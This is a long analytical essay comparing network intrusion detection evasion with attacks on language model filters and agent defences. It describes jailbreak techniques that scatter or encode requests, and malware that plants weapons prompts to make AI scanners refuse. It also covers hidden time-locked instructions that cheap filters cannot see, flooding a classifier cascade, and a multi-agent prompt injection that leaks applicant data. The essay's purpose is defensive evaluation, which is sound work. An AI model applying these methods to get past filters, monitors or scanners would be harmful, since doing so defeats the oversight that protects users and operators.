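A trained classifier is safer in this respect because its running time depends on the length of a text and hardly at all on the wording. The running time of a judge that writes out its reasoning before deciding is less predictable, because some inputs will lead it to write far more than others, and an attacker can look for those inputs.

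### Failing open or closed

When a fail-open system stops working, it leaves everything behind it reachable and unprotected. A fail-closed system cuts off access instead. Ptacek and Newsham point out that good firewalls fail closed, but a passive monitor can only fail open because it doesn't control the traffic.

A developer who puts a filter in front of a language model can choose whether requests still go through when the filter stops working. If they do (the filter fails open), anyone who can stop the filter can send the model unfiltered input. If they don't (it fails closed), that person can shut down the service for everybody. An outage is probably the lesser harm for an agent that can make payments, but a chatbot that recommends novels might as well keep running without the filter.

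The choice also arises on a smaller scale, whenever a single check takes too long or an input exceeds the filter's limit:

| What the system does with the input | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Passes it unchecked | A way around the filter |
| Checks only the beginning | An unchecked remainder |
| Blocks it | A way to make other people's long documents unusable, by adding text to them |
| Splits it and checks each piece | Higher costs for the operator, and a chance to spread an instruction over two pieces |
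| Passes it but restricts what the agent may do | A less useful agent |

It seems best to split ordinary documents into pieces that overlap somewhat, and to block inputs that no honest user would send. Crosby and Wallach describe limits that block such inputs. For example, the Apache web server by default accepts at most 100 header fields in a request, which is far more than most browsers send but too few for a slow algorithm to matter.

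They also describe a time-out that fails safely. A program that looks up internet addresses stops searching its stored answers after 100 entries in one bucket. It then proceeds as if it had no stored answer and queries another server, which takes longer but gives the right result. A filter has no such fallback. If it stops early and returns "nothing found", the application receives a wrong answer and can't tell that it is wrong.

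Smith and colleagues also point out that aborting slow checks or restarting a monitor when it falls behind keeps it running but leaves a gap in detection, so they preferred a faster algorithm. If a filter needs a time-out, it should return "not checked" as a separate result from "harmless", as Google's Model Armor now does.

### Turning the response against its owner

Attackers can also exploit a monitor's automatic responses. Some 1998 products could close connections or make a router block an address. Ptacek and Newsham warned that the sender's address on a packet is easy to forge, so an attacker can fake an attack from an innocent computer and the monitor will cut that computer off. If the forged address belongs to the servers that translate website names into addresses, the site loses much of its access to the internet. Routers can also hold only a limited number of blocking rules, so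 an attacker can use them up with fake attacks before launching the real one.

They concluded that some kinds of attack may never justify an automatic response, because anyone can fake them without receiving a reply. Closing a single connection by mistake does less damage than blocking an address by mistake.

In a language model application, the text that triggers an alarm may likewise come from someone other than the person the alarm affects. If a service suspends accounts after several flagged inputs, an attacker could get a colleague suspended by sharing a document that contains obvious injections. Blocking the flagged text is safer than suspending the account. If a filter adds new attacks to its own store, an attacker who gets ordinary text into that store can also make the filter flag other people's messages.

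In 2026, malware authors began to exploit refusals, which developers had built into the models themselves. Security teams increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files. In June, Ferreira's *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (2026) reported on malware with text about nuclear and biological weapons planted in a code comment. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer skips, so the text did not affect how the program ran. According to *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026), by the news agency Report, the security company Socket discovered the malware, and Anthropic's Claude stopped its analysis in Socket's tests.

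Other cases followed within months. *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a program for Apple computers with hidden prompts meant to make AI-assisted analysis show errors. In August, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reported a fake request about nuclear weapons in a malicious script. The security company ESET named this technique in *GuardBreaker*. By October there were enough examples for a survey, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), which calls the family "AI-analysis evasion".

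Socket's test shows that the trick can stop at least one model. According to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), public reports of the August case named no model or product that the text had defeated, so they show what the attackers intended but not that they succeeded. The trick will probably work mainly on systems that pass the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted data, according to an analysis quoted in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026). The trick doesn't affect signature rules or tools that observe programs as they run.

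BugsToday advises keeping the contents of a sample separate from the instructions to the model, combining the model with other methods, and escalating a file when the model refuses to analyse it. A refusal should never count as a clean result. A scanner that lets through files the model refused to analyse fails open, perhaps without its developers having decided that it should.

Attackers can also abuse escalation. If a scanner treats every refusal as suspicious, an attacker can plant the same text in a popular, harmless program to get that program blocked, as in the 1998 attack. Having people check files before the scanner blocks them would prevent most of the damage, as long as attackers can't produce such files faster than people can check them.

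Defenders may be able to use the effect themselves. Euronews' *Could 'banned topics' be the secret to stopping AI hackers?* (2026) raised that possibility in July, presumably because an attacker's AI agent might also refuse to continue.

### Filtering on a budget

The network rules about overload and failure apply to language model filters with little change. The computation needed to interpret the input is a newer problem. A search for "phf" takes little computation and gives an exact result if the monitor has time to run it. A small classifier can finish on time and still misclassify a text that the guarded model interprets easily. A better classifier needs more computation, which the operator pays for on every input, even though nearly all inputs are harmless.

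The usual compromise is a cascade, like the probe and judge that Google's researchers combined for Gemini. If the first check costs c₁ per input, the second costs c₂ and the first passes on a share p, the average cost is

c₁ + p · c₂.

The first check can raise many false alarms, because an alarm only leads to a second look.

Anthropic rebuilt its classifiers on this principle. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked the earlier design, which judged inputs and outputs separately. Some attackers had scattered a harmful request through a long harmless text. Others had the model answer in coded language that looked harmless when the output classifier had no access to the question. Such disguises can also make the model less capable. Two attacks that combined scattering with disguised answers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science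 questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

The researchers therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it. In the final version, a probe first reads the guarded model's activations. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system decides based on a weighted average of the two scores.

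Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
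| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The compute figures are relative to the first system, not the guarded model. If the older classifiers added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the first paper, the newest would add less than 1%.

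The formula explains much of the last reduction. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first used about a third as much computation as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so the average was 0.43 · c₂. By the paper's estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion. With the probe passing on 5.5% of traffic, the average falls to about 0.055 · c₂, roughly an eighth of the two-classifier figure. The cascade contributed less to the earlier drop from 150 to 27.8, because a newer, more efficient classifier alone accounted for a factor of three.

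The probe also helped because it made different mistakes from the classifier. The two agreed less often about which attacks were suspicious than two separate classifiers did, so each caught some attacks that the other missed. But on its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. These comparisons covered conversations of at most 20,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about very long ones.

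The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but its own figure for the older design is 0.073%, which makes the improvement much smaller. The safety results also rest on very few events. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities. If the new system were no better, attempts would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The guarded models and some of the test questions also changed between versions.

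Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions. This is good evidence that such attacks are hard to find. But the cascade of two classifiers had also held up in the paid programme, and experts outside the programme still found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

A cascade has two weaknesses of its own. The first is that an attack the first check misses never reaches the second. Anthropic set the threshold of its first classifier low enough to send the vast majority of known attacks to the second check, but a new kind of attack may score below it. The second weakness is that the cascade keeps average computation low only when traffic is ordinary. An attacker who floods the service with text that looks doubtful can push p from 5.5% towards 100%, which would multiply the computation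 used for filtering by about 18. Snort's two-stage search is open to the same kind of attack. In preliminary work, Smith and colleagues slowed it by a factor of up to 1,000, partly with packets that got many rules past the first stage.

An operator can limit how many resource-intensive checks one account may trigger. The operator must also either keep spare capacity or decide whether unchecked cases should pass.

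### Can a weaker filter ever be enough?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can detect every harmful prompt. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computing to solve, however many processors work on it. The version in the paper asks for

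r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

which means squaring the number r over and over, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Here n is the product of two large primes. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut, but anyone else has to do all t squarings.

An attacker can use such a puzzle to lock an encrypted instruction and hide both in ordinary-looking text. When a language model writes, it uses random numbers to choose among likely next words. The attacker has a model write a harmless prompt, but replaces the random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted instruction. Because these look random too, the prompt reads like any other. The guarded model in the proof recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the instruction. A filter without time for t squarings can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

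The paper has further results for other situations:

| What the filter reads | Special condition | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompt | Attacker and model share a secret key | All efficient ones | One-way functions exist |
| Prompt | The model has a public key | All efficient ones | Public-key encryption exists |
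| Prompt and answer | Harm is hard to recognise from the answer | All efficient ones, even slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

(A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.)

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. Nobody has refuted the assumptions in general, but particular puzzles can fail. Anyone who can factor n can solve the puzzle above quickly, and a large enough quantum computer could factor n. Ball and colleagues point to newer puzzles based on Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers think may resist quantum computers. Breaking one puzzle would therefore undermine one version of the proof, but it would not show that weaker filters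 are sufficient.

The larger doubt is about the model in the proof, which looks for hidden puzzles in its input and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour is contrived. An ordinary model would have to be told how to decode the message, and a filter could look for that instruction. Ball and colleagues argue in reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses become real ones. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed only theoretical until someone used it to steal over $60 million in 2016.

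The result therefore matters most to a developer who runs a model from a source they don't trust, because someone could have trained it to respond to hidden messages. For other developers, it rules out a guarantee that a filter will stop every attack, but a filter that uses little compute could still stop nearly all the attacks people actually try.

The theorem also covers only filters outside the model. A probe reads the model's internal activations and may find traces of an instruction that the model has decoded, though no one has proved that it would. Still, the theorem gives developers with access to the activations a reason to prefer probes.

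## Testing a filter against attackers who adapt

Nobody can guarantee that a filter will stop every attack, so developers have to rely on tests, whose results depend on how hard the tester tries to get past the filter. A filter that catches every attack on a list may miss many of them once somebody changes the wording. Network researchers had the same problem in the decade after 1998.

### The first public evaluations

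In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham complained that no credible public evaluation of network intrusion detection systems existed. The trade press compared products by their features and ease of use. Ptacek and Newsham wrote test scripts, which took a long time to design but could check a new product within minutes, and planned to release them. From 1999, other programmers shared free tools for similar purposes. For example, Fragrouter split traffic into fragments, and libwhisker helped testers disguise web requests.

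These tools could show whether a monitor missed a known trick, but not how many false alarms it raised on ordinary traffic. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded broader tests, run by MIT Lincoln Laboratory in 1998 and 1999, that measured both detection and false alarms. The laboratory's *DARPA Intrusion Detection evaluation* describes them as the first formal, repeatable evaluations of intrusion detection systems. Because real traffic contains private data, the laboratory generated artificial traffic for an imaginary air force base and mixed in about 300 attacks over ten weeks. Research groups received seven weeks of recordings with the attacks marked, to tune their systems before the test.

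In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh reviewed the published record of this work. The most serious objection was that nobody had shown that the artificial traffic would set off as many false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry many odd but legitimate packets, such as storms of reset messages, and McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included any in its normal traffic. The artificial traffic was also very light. On the four days McHugh checked, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations, compared with an average of 500 kilobits per second for a university building with about 100 workstations.

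The mix of attacks was unrealistic too. Probes, in which an attacker only looks for weak points, were by far the most common attacks on real networks but about a fifth of those in the data. The other attacks targeted a handful of machines, so a team could have reduced its false alarms by ignoring the rest of the base. McHugh didn't accuse anyone of this, and conceded that the faults might not have affected the results, but he thought the evaluators should have to show they hadn't. Researchers kept using the data, and Sommer and Paxson were still criticizing it in 2010.

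The attacks in a recording also stay the same however often a developer adjusts the monitor to catch them. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, describes the laboratory's next project, LARIAT, a testbed meant to make evaluation simpler.

### Altering attacks automatically

In *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits*, Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti (2004) used a program to alter ten published exploits. The program could generate between about a hundred and several hundred thousand variants of each. It ran these against vulnerable servers that Snort and RealSecure were monitoring, and stopped as soon as a variant got past.

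An altered exploit may no longer work, and a monitor that raises no alert for it has not missed a real attack. Vigna and colleagues therefore gave each exploit a check, which they call an oracle, to test whether it had worked. For example, the check might look for a file that a successful exploit creates in a known place. They discarded every variant that failed the check.

Both products detected all ten exploits in their original form. Variants of six exploits got past Snort, and variants of nine got past RealSecure. Vigna and colleagues warn against ranking the two products from these results, because the program tried only some of the possible variants. The testing company NSS had recently examined similar versions of both products by hand, using many of the same techniques, and had judged both quite resistant to evasion.

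One of the failures shows how a public test can mislead. Since 2000, a free tool had been hiding commands by inserting certain control characters. Both products supposedly removed such characters, but did so only in some combinations, including the one the tool used. Their makers had dealt with the published example, but other combinations could still hide commands.

In *Automatic generation and analysis of NIDS attacks*, Rubin, Jha and Miller (2004) wrote formal rules for altering an attack. A program could use these rules to derive every variant they allowed. They found weaknesses in Snort that would have let an attacker hide any attack sent over TCP.

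Vigna and colleagues ran their tests on an otherwise silent network and did not measure false alarms.

### Testing again after an update

*A Tool for Offline and Live Testing of Evasion Resilience* (Juan, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) presented idsprobe, which makes altered copies of recorded traffic. The recording doesn't have to contain an attack, because the tester writes a rule for some harmless text in it, then compares the monitor's output on each copy with its output on the original. This tests how the monitor reads traffic separately from how good its attack rules are. Recordings make tests easy to repeat, but some defences, such as normalisers that change packets, need a live network, so idsprobe can also replay its recordings on one.

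The researchers made 196 altered recordings from five originals and ran Snort and Bro on them. Both found the text in the same cases, but they differed in their warnings about suspicious traffic. Snort failed to warn about conflicting copies of the same data if both had the same checksum, and it gave false warnings about packets that close a connection. A new version of Snort, released during the project, no longer gave the false warnings but did not flag one conflict that the older version had flagged.

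On 24 hours of real traffic, Bro gave about 26,500 warnings, the older version of Snort 228,600, and the newer version 8,300. Bro reported only one case of a repeated packet carrying different data, and that case was real but harmless. The older Snort reported it too, but among 36,873 warnings of the same type, so an analyst would probably never have noticed it.

Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2012), in *Evasion Techniques*, reviewed five ways of evading detection and tested all but one, overloading the monitor, on Snort and two commercial products. Each experiment began with attacks that the product detected. In one experiment, a successful attack on a mail server produced a particular email, so the researchers could check whether the attack still worked after they altered it.

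| Change to the attack | Product A | Product B | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or overlapping packets | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Small TCP segments | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Disguised attack code | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Web requests rewritten in nine ways | Same alerts | Same alerts | Alerts changed every time |
| Database attacks rewritten in five ways | Missed four | Missed four | Missed four |

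(Overlapping segments did get through when they were small, but Cheng and colleagues attribute this to their size.)

The products had become much better at handling duplicate data since 1998, but all three still had trouble with reassembly. Because the researchers varied only the size of the segments, they could trace Snort's failure to its cause. Snort detected the attack in 3-byte segments but missed it in 2-byte segments, because with 2-byte segments the text it inspected was too short for its rule to match. Some disguised web requests made Snort raise more alerts than the plain ones because the disguises set off other rules, so anyone who only counted alerts would have thought that detection had improved.

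In the best of these studies, the tester first confirms that the monitor detects the unaltered attack, since a later miss could otherwise be due to bad configuration. The tester then runs each altered attack against a real target to check whether it still works. Changing one thing at a time helps to find the cause of a miss, and repeating the tests after every update can reveal new faults, as it did with Snort.

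### Why old attacks make a filter look better

Developers often test language model filters on a fixed list of known attacks. Suppose a filter catches 98 out of 100. An attacker who finds the two that get through can use them every time, so the attacker's success rate may be close to 100% instead of 2%. The developer may also have trained the filter on the same or similar attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. For example, a model trained to resist prompt injections let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones.

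Four of the 12 defences were filters. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. These rates do not predict how often real attacks will succeed. The automated attacker received the filter's confidence score after each attempt and had a lot of computing power, because the researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

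Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker. Against a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% with it.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets, revising its strategy as it went. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked the model's answers before the user received them. Checking answers this way is easier than filtering inputs, since the developer presumably knew which secrets to look for.

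### People as testers

Nasr and colleagues held a public red-teaming competition, in which more than 500 participants attacked systems to find their weaknesses. On a selected set of cases, the researchers' automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the program. But a developer who relies only on automated tests will probably miss some weaknesses.

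Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct entries in two public competitions achieved their goal. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 35 tries. Skill varies too much for this estimate to be exact, but it shows why a test result means little without the number of attempts.

Anthropic's paid testing of its classifiers is more informative in this respect, because the company reported both attempts and estimated hours. Outside experts still broke a version that had held up in that testing. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at best fail to prove that a defence is broken.

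### Benchmarks in 2026

Some recent benchmarks at least partly address these problems. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) still uses fixed attacks, but it states this and makes no claims about adaptive attackers. It also sets each detector's threshold before the final tests, so nobody can tune it to the test results.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) includes an adaptive test for agents that read web pages. The test starts with an existing injection, and if that fails, a program revises it based on the agent's response. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with invented private data, which the tester resets before each attempt. The researchers define a successful attack before they begin. Vigna and colleagues took much the same precautions in 2004, using a program that could restart a server and clean up after each exploit.

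*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol in which the attacker knows the defence's rules. The tester measures how many attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still does, and how often it asks the user for approval. The protocol also states in advance what a good or bad result would mean, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

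When developers attack their own filters, the attacks they call "adaptive" may adapt very little. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that its detection rate rose when a model reworded jailbreaks to evade it. However, the model only tried to make the prompts less similar to a store of known attacks, which is one part of the filter. An attacker who targeted the whole filter might have done better. In a second test, the attacker used established injection patterns, which is closer to using a fixed list than to adapting.

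*WARD* (2026) describes a more demanding approach. During training, a program searches for attacks that get past the current filter, and the developers retrain the filter on those attacks and repeat the process. Nasr and colleagues note that, in image recognition, only such training gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack the search covered. Developers therefore still need testers who use different methods.

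Another problem is that benchmarks leave out some kinds of attack altogether. PIAtlas, the classification by Damianakis and Psounis, has six classes based on how the attacker constructs the text. The agent benchmarks that developers commonly use contain only two to four of them. Nearly every attack includes a direct instruction, which is the first class. The table compares the other five in a group of 13 benchmarks and in a competition where people could adapt to the defences:

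| What the attack text does | Share of benchmark attacks | Share of competition entries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates a trusted source | 35% | 76% |
| Disguises its wording | 5% | 69% |
| Gives a reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Sets up a role or fictional situation | 14% | 4% |
| Dictates the form of the answer | 8% | 12% |

A filter could do well on such benchmarks even if it recognised disguised text poorly. But the competition involved only an email assistant, and most entries failed, so the last column shows what people tried, not what worked. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks report which classes they cover and include a part in which attackers adapt.

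### A test sheet for a filter

A developer could apply the network method to a filter that protects an email assistant. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The developer collects 240 known attacks and runs them in a sandbox with the filter switched off. The assistant follows 220 of them. With the filter on, it catches 200 of these 220, and the developer records the other 20 as ordinary misses. The 200 caught attacks become the baseline, so any miss in the later tests must come from a change to the attack or to the system.

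The tester then changes one thing about each of the 200 attacks. If the filter passes an altered attack, it goes on to the assistant, which shows whether it still works:

| Test | Caught | Missed and worked | Missed but failed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Reworded | 168 | 24 | 8 |
| Translated | 130 | 56 | 14 |
| Split over two documents | 90 | 18 | 92 |
| Adaptive tester, up to 50 tries for each attack | 64 | 124 | 12 |

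The developer should probably deal with translation first, since 56 of the translated attacks did harm, compared with only 18 of the split ones. The filter caught only 90 of the split attacks, the fewest for any single change, but most split attacks didn't work on the assistant. The difference between the 18 harmful split attacks and the 24 harmful reworded ones is small enough to be chance.

The attacks that failed anyway are worth keeping, because a newer model may follow instructions that the current one can't. The assistant may also behave differently on each run, so a few failures don't prove an attack harmless. An attack that works on one run in five has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row.

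An attack should count as successful only if it has an effect the developer can check, such as the assistant sending a private message to the wrong address. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand because, they warn, models that judge success automatically can also be fooled.

The sheet also needs harmless inputs:

| Harmless emails | Number tested | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
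| Ordinary | 10,000 | 12 (0.12%) |
| Ordinary, translated | 1,000 | 21 (2.1%) |
| About computer security | 500 | 35 (7%) |

Testers should apply the same changes to harmless emails as to attacks. A filter that blocked every email in a foreign language would catch every translated attack, and only the second row would show that it also blocked harmless ones.

Suppose lowering the filter's threshold cuts the number of translated attacks that work from 56 to 15 but raises the number of blocked security emails from 35 to 90. Whether that is an improvement depends on who uses the assistant. The developer should rerun every row, not just those the update was meant to change. The adaptive tester also has to start again, because the attacks that beat the old filter are now a fixed list that wasn't adapted to the new one.

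### Publishing the tests

Ptacek and Newsham argued for openness and urged customers to demand source code from every vendor, since only one of the four products they tested came with it. They thought marketing claims were no basis for trust, and they saw no reason to believe that skilled attackers were unaware of the products' weaknesses. Ten years later, Juan and colleagues noted that a commercial tester had begun to cover evasion, but outsiders could not inspect or extend its tests.

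Mutz and colleagues explain that vendors kept their rules secret partly to make evasion harder. Publishing a test suite that contains working attacks is riskier than publishing rules, and an attacker can use a program like the one Vigna and colleagues wrote as easily as a tester can. The argument for restraint in publishing attacks seems stronger for language models. A vendor can fix a detection system that fails to verify checksums, but nobody knows how to permanently remove a weakness from a trained filter, so a published attack may keep working for longer.

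Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their methods. They published anyway, because they thought it more dangerous for developers to deploy defences that only appear robust. They also disclosed the competition's purpose and scope to the companies whose models it used.

Keeping old attacks secret would achieve little now. Damianakis and Psounis combined 20 public datasets into a free collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. But for a new attack on a product in use, it seems reasonable to tell the vendor first, then publish the kind of failure and its rate, and to hold back the working attack text until there is a fix, or indefinitely if there isn't one. The test software, the harmless inputs and the definition of success help an attacker much less, and others need them to repeat the test.

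Besides limiting misuse, keeping some test attacks private helps stop developers from training on them, deliberately or not. Such training would raise their scores without making their filters much better. But outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the private attacks, which was the objection to commercial testing in 2008.

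## Limiting what an undetected attack can do

Some attacks will get past a filter however carefully a developer tests it. Network defenders had the same problem with their monitors, and much of their progress came from making a missed attack less useful to the attacker.

### What became of network detection

Encryption hid much of what network monitors used to inspect. A browser that uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, encrypts each request before it leaves the computer, and the server decrypts it on arrival. A passive monitor between them still gets a copy of every packet, but the string "phf" no longer appears in any of them. In their 2007 guide for NIST, Scarfone and Mell warned that network sensors could not detect attacks inside encrypted traffic, and advised organisations to inspect the traffic before encryption or after decryption, for instance with host-based software. According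 to Google, the share of pages loaded in Chrome that were encrypted rose from less than half in early 2015 to more than nine in ten.

Some organisations decrypt traffic at a gateway, inspect it and encrypt it again. The gateway then holds passwords and private messages in readable form, which makes it a valuable target. Other organisations rely more on host-based detection, since each computer already decrypts its own traffic.

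Other measures don't depend on detection. Patching removes a flaw, so exploits of that flaw fail whether or not a monitor detects them. Segmentation divides a network so that an attacker who takes over one computer can reach only a few others, and access control limits what each user and program may do. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) advises organisations not to trust a computer just because it is on their own network.

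Network monitoring is still useful for what encryption leaves visible, mainly the addresses, timing and volume of traffic. A monitor can detect that an office computer has contacted a server known to control malware, or that it sent out 50 gigabytes overnight. Monitoring also covers printers, cameras and other devices that can't run security software.

In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form, and the website's database runs it as a command. The monitors that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2012 missed most rewritten versions of these attacks. The lasting remedy was to change how websites send commands to their databases. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites.

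### Why language models lack the same remedy

David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the article in December 2025. The article warns security staff not to assume they can fix prompt injection the same way as SQL injection.

The fix for databases is the parameterised query. The developer sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___", and sends the user's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value to put in the gap, so nothing the user types can become a command.

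A language model doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. In David C's example, a recruiter's system tells a model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, and then adds the CV. If the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV, the model receives both instructions in one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give it less weight, but because the distinction isn't inherent to the technology, David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection.

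David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should assume that an attacker who can get text to the model can use any tool the model can use, and should limit those tools with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

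This argument is based on how models work and doesn't prove that training could never produce a reliable boundary. But even a model that nearly always ignores injected instructions differs from a parameterised query, which works however the attacker words the text.

### A planner that never reads the email

In 2023, Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed building an assistant from two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by name, such as "summary 1", without reading it.

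*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a weakness that Google DeepMind researchers found in this idea. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a new action, but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then carries out the right steps but sends the document to the attacker.

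CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses both problems. It would handle the request about Bob as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts a name and an address, fetches the document and sends it.
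2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes. The privileged model never reads them.
3. The quarantined model extracts the name and address. The address must have the form of an email address, so a paragraph of instructions would not pass.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. These labels are called capabilities.
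5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Here the address came from notes that other people can edit, so the policy may block the email or ask the user to approve the address.

The labels follow the data through the program. If the program computes z from x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y),

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

So z counts as untrusted if either x or y does, and only people who may read both may read z. A typical policy lets the assistant send data d to a set of people P only if

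P ⊆ readers(d).

The fixed program protects the choice and order of actions (the control flow), and the labels protect the data those actions use (the data flow). Neither depends on recognising an attack, so rewording or translating the injection doesn't help the attacker add an action.

The guarantee has limits. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL trusts the user's request, so someone may trick the user into pasting in a malicious one. They also describe side channels, which leak information indirectly. If a program fetches a public web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can read that page's access log can work out the number by counting the requests. An organisation with hundreds of tools also has to write and maintain a policy for each.

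### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for such defences, has 97 harmless tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. Reported results for CaMeL on these tasks vary widely. In a revised version of the original paper, CaMeL completes 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter and found that it completed 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59. None of the 629 attacks in that test succeeded against CaMeL.

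*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner. In 22 other cases, the plan didn't accomplish the task. CaMeL blocked most of the remaining 26, although none contained an attack. These blocks are in effect false alarms, because the labels record where data came from and not whether anyone has tampered with it.

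CaMeL's fixed plan reduces task completion even without label policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL without these policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents had to complete together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before reading the data. An ordinary agent can try something else when it finds an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its program.

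### Successors in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages, and CaMeL protected each of them. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinator handled the database text as data, but then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

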